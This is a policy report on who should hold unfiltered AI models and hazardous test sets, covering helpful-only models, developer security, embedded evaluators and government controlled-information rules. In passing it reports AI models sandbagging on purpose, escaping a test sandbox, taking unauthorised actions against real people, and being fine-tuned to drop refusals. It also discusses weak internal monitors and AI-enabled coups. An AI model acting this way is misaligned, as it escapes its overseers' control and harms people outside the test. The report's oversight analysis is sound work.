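# Who should hold unfiltered AI models and hazardous test sets

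## What unfiltered models and hazardous test sets are, and what it means to hold them

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Government institutes and private firms run such tests too. In this report, an evaluator is any person or organization that tests a model, inside or outside the company that made it. The tests rely on two kinds of material that could do harm if misused. An unfiltered model is any version of an AI model whose refusal training, filters or both are absent or reduced. A hazardous test set is a stored collection of harmful prompts, reference answers, attack tasks or transcripts that evaluators use to test models or safeguards.

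Somebody has to keep this material and decide who else may use it, and existing rules give little guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

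### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, divides training into two stages. The first and more expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behavior.

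Refusal comes mostly from post-training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the kind of answer they rated well, according to an earlier update from the same project by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. Developers add adversarial training, in which they write attacks meant to draw out harmful replies and train the model to refuse them. The trained model need not refuse outright. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that with GPT-5 the company began training models to be as helpful as safety limits allow. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a party or someone building a bomb.

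All of this changes the weights. The other layer consists of filters, which are programs outside the model, usually classifiers, that check the user's prompt or the model's answer and can block either. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates each answer together with the surrounding conversation, which makes harmful requests harder to disguise, and runs its more compute-intensive check only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged. OpenAI's filters for biology likewise start with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology.

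Filters normally run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copied the weights of an ordinary released model would get the model without its filters and would only have to undo its training. That may not take long. Bengio and colleagues report that even techniques designed to make a model resist harmful modification can fail after further training on fewer than 100 examples. Anyone who guards the weights of a capable model is therefore guarding a potential unfiltered model, even if no version with that label exists.

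### Where unfiltered models come from

Evaluators most often ask for the helpful-only model, which its makers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Researchers in two fellowship programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, built several for *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. In their simplest method, they trained a finished assistant on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, first by imitation and then by reward, and mixed in some mathematics problems to preserve its general abilities. The training data were entirely in English, yet the models also complied with harmful prompts in Chinese.

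Outsiders can do the same to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The researchers tested two models altered this way, from the Chinese Qwen family. One was Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and the other was an "abliterated" Qwen3.5, whose internals someone had edited to suppress refusals.

A base model is unfiltered in a different way, because its developer has not yet trained it to refuse. It is awkward to use, since to get an answer a tester has to write the request as the script of a conversation and let the model continue it, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did with the base version of Olmo 3, a small open model. It may also still refuse some requests. When the fellowship researchers taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations, some of the models then often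 refused harmful requests.

The remaining route is to take a released model and loosen its filters or switch them off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. The previous pair worked the same way, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos inconsistently, with "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another. The second description is overstated. Mythos 5.1 still had its refusal training, so in Anthropic's own tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

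So "unfiltered" is a matter of degree, even for helpful-only models. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused prompts from a standard harmful set. Other helpful-only models had stranger faults. Jinx suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. When testers gave the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 a goal that a good score on simple arithmetic would have hindered, it deliberately did badly more often than the ordinary version did. Better training removed many of these faults, but not all. A custodian should not assume that an unfiltered model otherwise behaves like the ordinary one.

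Testers want unfiltered models because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. If a model declines to plan the production of a virus, the tester learns that the safeguard held against that wording, but not what a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round safeguards) might bring out later. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes abilities that may survive intact behind a "refusal gate". Refusals by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 lowered its results in expert probing and in automated tests on known biological weapons, so the company took several of its scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Testers can also mistake a reply that doesn't refuse for one that complies, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* counts refusal and harm separately. Some tests may not need an unfiltered model.

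### What hazardous test sets contain

The label covers material of very different danger, and much depends on whether the set includes answers.

Test sets that contain only questions, without answers, are the least hazardous kind. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity, and a classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe. Almost anyone could have written the requests, and a thief would gain next to nothing from them. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, on a Stanford site, even offers the individual replies of 81 test subjects. A question written by an expert can give something away, since it may point to the step where amateurs fail, but a thief would still have to do the work.

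Questions with expert answers are more serious. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is a multiple-choice exam that includes images. Experts score an average of 0.221 out of 1. Because experts get most of the questions wrong, the answer key contains knowledge that is hard to find, even if no single item would help a novice much.

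Prompts that defeat safeguards are dangerous for as long as they work. Charnock and colleagues warn that a leaked set of adversarial prompts could help attackers design better ones. A developer who learns of the leak can make the leaked prompts lose most of their value by retraining the model or adjusting its filters. Nobody can make these changes to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

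The hazard in attack tasks lies mostly in the solutions. One SecureBio test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses while evading the screening that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. A one-sentence description of the task reveals little, but a correct solution would be part of a weapon. The grading program is also sensitive, because an attacker could use it to check his own designs. It is uncertain how useful that would be, since Anthropic doubts that a good score on this test means the design would work biologically. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards.

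Transcripts of harmful output are the easiest kind to overlook, because they accumulate as a by-product of testing. Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts may reveal information about specific pathogens, the methods testers used to get more out of the model, or weak points in its safeguards. Evaluators who put a harmless list of questions to a capable unfiltered model and save the replies may therefore end up with a hazardous test set worth stealing.

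### Custody and access

A custodian holds a copy of a model or test set and decides who else may use it. Access is the ability to use a model or test set, with or without holding a copy. People often confuse the two, and many disputes about "sharing" a model concern only one of them. For example, an evaluator can send prompts to a helpful-only model over a network connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues class this as their shallowest level of model access.

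An evaluator who runs a secret test over the developer's connection has to send the questions to the developer's machines. If those machines keep logs, the developer gets a copy. Each side may therefore have something to protect from the other in the same test.

Three things can go wrong: a leak, misuse of access, or a containment failure. In a leak, a copy is lost or an unauthorised person uses it, as when an intruder takes the weights or an employee posts the answer key. Misuse of access happens when someone with permission to use the model or test set does harm with it. Charnock and colleagues give the extreme case of an evaluator who gets the helpful-only model to help them mount a cyberattack. In a containment failure, a model being tested acts on systems outside the test, though no copy of it is lost. Anthropic reports one such failure, which it rated low in severity. While an outside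 partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and read files outside it.

These failures call for different precautions. Strong network security protects against theft but does little to stop an approved user with bad intentions. Vetting and records of use matter more for that risk. None of these measures fixes a badly built sandbox. Moving custody to a different body may therefore reduce one of these risks while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

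The harm a leaked or misused model could do depends on its uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1, mostly in its helpful-only form, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. These ratings are a rough guide at best, because there were so few raters and the chemists agreed so little.

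A leaked test set does harm in two ways. It may help attackers, to the degree that its contents are dangerous, and it makes the test unreliable. Leaked questions can end up in the training data of later models and raise their scores without a matching rise in ability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination. In safety testing, a model can look more dangerous than it is because it has memorised the answers, or safer than it is because it has learned to refuse those particular questions. Contamination can affect even questions that could not help an attacker, so an evaluator may have good reason to keep a harmless set private.

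Rules for dangerous physical materials rely on counting. A laboratory can list its vials, notice that one is missing, and destroy the stock when the work ends. Copying model weights or a test set leaves the original in place, so an inventory does not reveal the copying. A borrower who deletes a file on request may have kept another copy, and the custodian cannot recall copies it does not know about. The weights of a large model are somewhat harder to copy unnoticed than a test set that fits in an email, because they take time to move and the traffic may attract notice.

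### Who holds what today

- Developers hold the weights of their own closed models, the filters, and the helpful-only versions. Anthropic made such versions of both Mythos 5.1 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model too.
- Approved customers can use models with looser filters, such as Mythos 5.2, without holding a copy.
- Outside evaluators get temporary access, sometimes to versions without the training against harmful replies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that a version with limited safety training may be useful to them and expects security guarantees in return.
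- Specialist groups such as SecureBio write many of the biological test sets, which developers then run on their own models.
- The public already has modified open-weight models that rarely refuse, along with the milder test sets.

There are five main positions on who ought to hold this material:

1. Developers should keep it, because they already have the weights and the staff who know how to protect them.
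2. Governments should hold it and treat it as controlled information, that is, information, classified or not, whose sharing law or regulation restricts.
3. A network of licensed bodies should hold it under common rules, much as US law lets only registered entities and cleared people possess select agents, the pathogens and toxins on an official list.
4. An independent steward should hold it and release it in tiers, each with its own conditions on the user and the setting.
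5. Secrecy buys little, because so much of the material, or something close to it, is already in public hands.

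## The case for leaving them with the developers

A company that trains a large model holds the weights whatever anyone else decides. If it gave its helpful-only version to a ministry, a licensed laboratory or an independent steward, it would still have its own copy, and thieves would have a second copy to target. Ordering the company to delete that version would change little, because a small amount of further training can remove the refusals from the ordinary version. The case for developer custody is therefore that the weights should stay in one well-guarded place and testers should come to them.

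Small evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, disclosed two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models on METR's account, and they used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed METR's servers and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The mistake would have mattered far more if METR had kept an unreleased model's weights behind that endpoint. The incidents don't show that developers are safer, however, since a company may never publish its own near misses.

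The argument that material should stay where it already is supports leaving model weights with the developer, but it works less well for hazardous test sets. Groups such as SecureBio write many of the biological ones, so giving those to a developer adds a holder. By the same argument, many of the questions should stay with the groups that wrote them.

### What guarding the weights takes

The usual standard for judging a developer's security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research institute RAND. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

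| Level | Attack the developer could probably stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
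| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To move up this scale, the RAND researchers advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the interfaces through which people use the model, and run a programme against insider threats. Special hardware can keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. For level 5, the highest, the researchers add physical limits on how fast data can leave the protected network, so that copying a very large file would take too long to go unnoticed. They thought no developer at the time could reach that level without help from national-security agencies.

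Most of the work of securing model weights gets harder with every extra holder, which is the best technical argument for leaving them with the developers. The argument depends on the developers' own security, though, and companies have made only modest claims about theirs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. The standard it claimed to meet did not cover targeted state operations or what it called sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 used RAND's security scale to recommend, rather than claim, level 2 for models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Neither company claimed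 that it could stop a state that had made stealing the weights a priority.

RAND's scale also measures only resistance to theft. It doesn't cover misuse by an employee, who could type a harmful request into a helpful-only model through an internal tool without stealing its weights.

### Testing through the developer's interface

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside testers worked over a connection to the developer's servers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected details of this access when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the leading models. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai each reported giving some outside tester a helpful-only or base model with no filters. The deepest access Google DeepMind gave was to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters switched off. OpenAI gave testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access before a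 release, while xAI reported more than five. The institute recorded no such access for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

These answers come mostly from the companies. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they were. Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body under the industry ministry.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the institute that they do not log or keep testers' prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible, and Anthropic says its outside evaluators use settings that prevent storage. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies should not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. Keeping no records protects hazardous test sets from the developer. But if the developer later suspects a tester of using a helpful-only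 model to plan an attack, it has no record to check, so it has to rely on having picked trustworthy people.

OpenAI set out its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, testers get models intended for the public, but when a test needs a helpful-only version, OpenAI provides one under stricter security. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the result.

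The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this account matter more for custody. Testers must get written approval before they publish their work, and confidential information includes output from any model, version or snapshot that is not publicly available on the proposed publication date. For an ordinary pre-release test, that restriction can lapse when the product is released. A helpful-only version is never released, so under this wording a tester who found something alarming in one would still need OpenAI's permission to publish it years later. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but a company could plausibly call a helpful-only model a trade secret.

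### Bringing testers inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that access to a finished model just before release also comes too late for some of the worst risks, which arise while a company is using the model internally. Many of these risks, it argues, depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and a tester with only remote access to the model sees none of that. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but a tester certainly can't examine a monitoring system by sending questions to a chat model.

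In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic acted first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some would help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider who has seen the material can publish a reasoned conclusion instead.

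The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That access presumably includes helpful-only models. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, unless someone explicitly approves an exception, details of its models' architecture. It says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work for rival companies, and a leak would be damaging while the details rarely matter to a risk assessment. The six are not allowed to share what they learn with the rest of METR.

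Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three access tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access under the same publication terms as the middle tier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

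OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

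Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits, stating that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

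| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What the developer can have removed | Who can hold up publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-release tests (2025) | OpenAI | Confidential information, including output of unreleased models | OpenAI, by withholding approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material in categories fixed beforehand, as Anthropic interprets them | Anthropic has no veto |
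| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for a delay |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which by definition include helpful-only versions. If it tested one and found something serious, it could not tell the public. It would still give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the executives would read it.

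Apollo's agreement has a different gap, because Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if employees outside a pre-approved list approach Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

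### What happens inside the company

Developers have explained their rules for outsiders in far more detail than those for their own staff. OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing covers when an outsider may use a helpful-only model and what the contract requires. It omits how many employees can use one, who approves them, and whether anyone reviews their prompts. Anthropic's two-person rule from May 2025 covers access to weights, not permission to send prompts. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company tightly restricts its own use of helpful-only models, and a company that does would lose little by publishing its rule.

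Some evidence comes from a related control, the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At Anthropic, METR reviewed a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report, with examples of past misbehavior and how the monitors had responded. As 春夏冬 recounts, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version had led them to expect, and they urged Anthropic to test it end to end with people playing the attacker. These monitors are meant to catch models, and a company might watch its staff more closely. But an employee misusing a helpful-only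 agent would leave many of the same traces, and a weak monitor could miss them too.

Outside evaluators found these weaknesses, or at least documented them, while the weights stayed where they were. That counts in favour of developer custody.

### The developer as judge of its own product

A developer that holds the unfiltered model also decides who tests it, and it has billions of dollars at stake in the results. The company loses money when a test delays a release, but it may lose nothing for some time if a tester misses a danger.

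METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that even a cooperative company may limit what outsiders can check and publish. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and studying internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than in the terms it announced in October. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that rivals could use it. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed the redactions and the dropped check, and said that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

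These redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had gone further in an earlier review, which Anthropic could have vetoed but did not. It wrote that the risk from misaligned models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because the safeguards worked.

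Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people and, above all, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged a version of this problem, saying that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its later access to companies. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

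Anthropic likens its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fails on the point Gyges raises, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Not every evaluator meets Anthropic's own test of independence, which rules out financial dependence on the company being evaluated. Anthropic directly pays one of them, the consultancy Accenture. It says it would prefer to have evaluators paid from a pooled fund or public money, but neither exists yet.

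Even an evaluator with secure funding would lack an agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She argues that the evidence should be public, so that many people can argue over it and standards can develop. Her argument weighs against any arrangement in which a few trusted people see the material and everyone else reads their verdict, whether those people work for a government laboratory or an independent steward.

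Most of these complaints are about who may test and publish, not about who holds the weights. A law could make a developer admit testers it had not chosen, protect them from dismissal and limit what the developer could redact, all while the weights stayed where they are. At present, developers set nearly all of these terms in contracts they draft. Years before the embedded programmes, a SecureBio employee commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* wished that the US government would require access for groups like his, and supposed that otherwise it was up to each company. The EU's voluntary code goes somewhat further. Companies that sign it must arrange qualified outside testing unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

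### A few people with an unrestricted model

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, take control of a state. That would be worse than the outside threats to the developer and the commercial bias discussed so far.

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working for the new rulers, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. An AI workforce able to do those jobs would remove that check. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems built to be openly loyal to one leader, and about secret loyalties that someone plants during training and that survive in systems later used by the army or the government. They also worry about exclusive access, in which a few insiders can use much stronger abilities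 in planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking than anyone else has.

Helpful-only models make a coup easier. When AI does the work of soldiers and clerks, a model trained to refuse to help with a coup can partly replace their refusal. Helpful-only models have no such training, and developers routinely build them. Restricting access lowers the risk of a leak, but it also leaves fewer people who would notice what those with access are doing.

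Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules that forbid their models from assisting a coup, whoever gives the instruction, and to apply those rules inside the company too. They call for audits that look for hidden loyalties, security strong enough to stop insiders tampering with training, and more openness about what the models can do and how the company uses them. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no single group has them alone. They want governments to make such protections compulsory.

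Sharing capabilities is compatible with the advice to keep few copies, because a developer could let a legislature's staff or a watchdog use a strong model remotely while keeping the weights. The argument for sharing is instead a reason to doubt that limiting access to a handful of senior people makes a helpful-only model safe.

Defenders of developer custody can reply that ordinary internal controls address much of this risk. A company could require two people from different departments to approve each use of a helpful-only model, keep logs that its executives cannot edit, and preserve refusals to help anyone seize power even in versions that answer questions about viruses. Outsiders embedded at the company could read the logs. METR's access at Anthropic already extends to training, where someone would have to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

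That reply describes what a company could do. The people the controls must restrain also appoint the security staff, write the rules and sign the evaluators' contracts, so a determined chief executive could weaken the controls before misusing the model. The embedded programmes also have a different target. Apollo is looking for models that work against OpenAI, whereas a model helping OpenAI's leadership seize power would be following its instructions. Controls would answer the argument much better if someone outside management held a copy of the logs and only that person could end the evaluators' access.

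The urgency of this depends on how close AI is to replacing skilled people. In autumn 2026, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. METR's finding is only indirect evidence, because a coup would demand different skills, but it suggests there is still some time to write binding rules. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

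## The case for government custody, and the model of controlled information

Binding rules for AI companies would need a government to write and enforce them. Under government custody, an official body would also hold unfiltered models and hazardous test sets itself, or at least decide who else may hold them. The argument for government custody relies on legal powers that no company has.

Some of the knowledge that testers look for in AI models is classified. To find out whether a model can correct a flawed nuclear weapon design, someone has to know the right design, and in the United States that person needs a security clearance. An AI company employee without one could not write the answer key or lawfully read it. Anthropic has acknowledged that the sensitivity of this information makes it hard for a private company to assess nuclear risks alone.

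Governments can also vet people more thoroughly than employers. An official investigator can check an applicant's account of his debts, foreign contacts and past against police and intelligence records. If a company catches an employee copying its test set, it can dismiss and sue him, but only a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence. The threat of prison probably deters some insiders, but it deters a foreign intelligence service much less, and prosecution comes too late to recover a file that the thief has already passed on.

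A public body can also run the same test on every company's models, whereas each developer tests its own models by its own methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ran such a test in 2026. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. But the investigators were testing models with their safeguards in place, so they didn't need an unfiltered model. The value of comparing models is a reason to give a public body access to them, but only sometimes a reason to give it copies to hold.

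Similarly, national-security agencies can help developers secure their own buildings, and the RAND researchers thought developers would need such help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI.

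The case for full government custody is strongest for test sets that contain state secrets, because the government already holds those secrets and nobody else lawfully can.

### What governments have today

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its earlier agreements covered OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models never released to the public. Developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, so a government office already regularly uses unfiltered models. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and comment through the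 interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Classified networks have no ordinary internet connection, so testing a model on one normally requires putting a copy inside it, on government machines or in a data centre run by a cleared contractor. Holding a copy there starts to turn access into custody. NIST did not announce who controls such copies or what happens to them after the test.

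President Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger role on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

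Participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly said that this part of the order does not authorize a licensing scheme. The benchmarking covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons, which are the subject of many of the most sensitive test sets.

The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework setting the terms of access. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House has not published the framework, which was due to set requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, the terms a custodian would need. People familiar with a White House briefing told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs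 of who used them and limits on employees' access. They also said that companies should submit models in nearly the form they plan to release, and that open models are exempt.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit on employees to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, the framework would restrict what a company does internally with an unreleased model, which is the gap in developer custody that outsiders find hardest to observe. The restriction would last at most 30 days and apply only if the company volunteered.

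Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before release and has run the same hacking tests on open and closed models to measure the gap between them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and with drawing skilled people into government despite lower pay. They also point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. Official status does not prevent accidents either. In July 2026, models under test at the institute took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

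Officials in both countries rely on the companies for access, and the companies can withdraw it. None of these arrangements makes a government the main custodian of any models or test sets.

### How controlled information works

A government that wanted to hold test sets itself could build on existing rules. Ordinary US classification begins when an authorised official judges that disclosure would damage national security, marks the document and sets a date or event for its release. It covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. Congress and past presidents have created other regimes for information that does not fit these rules well.

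Restricted Data is the strictest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which followed a similar law of 1946, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. The rule applies without any action by an official, so people often call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a secret feature of a bomb on her own has produced Restricted Data as she writes it down.

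Safeguards Information is unclassified information about the protection of nuclear plants and materials, such as a reactor's detailed security plan or the location of equipment that a saboteur would want to reach. Guards, contractors and local police have to use it, and giving them all clearances would be impractical. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally requires a background check with fingerprints and a need to know the particular information for one's work. When Congress created the category in 1980, it told the commission to apply the minimum restrictions necessary. Penalties can apply to anyone who breaks the rules, including people who don't work for a plant.

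Controlled Unclassified Information is a much broader category with milder rules. President Obama created the system in 2010 to replace inconsistent agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". Agencies cannot invent their own categories. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must already call for protecting the information, and the National Archives keeps the list of categories. Safeguards Information is on that list, with its own stricter rules. The system covers information that the government holds or that others create or hold on its behalf, but not what a company produces for itself.

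| | Restricted Data | Safeguards Information | Controlled Unclassified Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, by definition; the Department of Energy interprets it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets criteria, and holders apply them to documents | Agencies, within categories listed by the National Archives |
| Who may hold it | People with a suitable clearance and a need to know | People who pass a background check and need to know, with some exemptions for officials | Anyone whose use serves a lawful government purpose |
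| Penalty | Up to life in prison for disclosure meant to harm the United States or help another country; up to ten years if the person had reason to believe it would | Civil fines; up to two years in prison for a wilful breach, and longer if meant to harm the United States | Discipline or loss of a contract; criminal penalties only where another law provides them |
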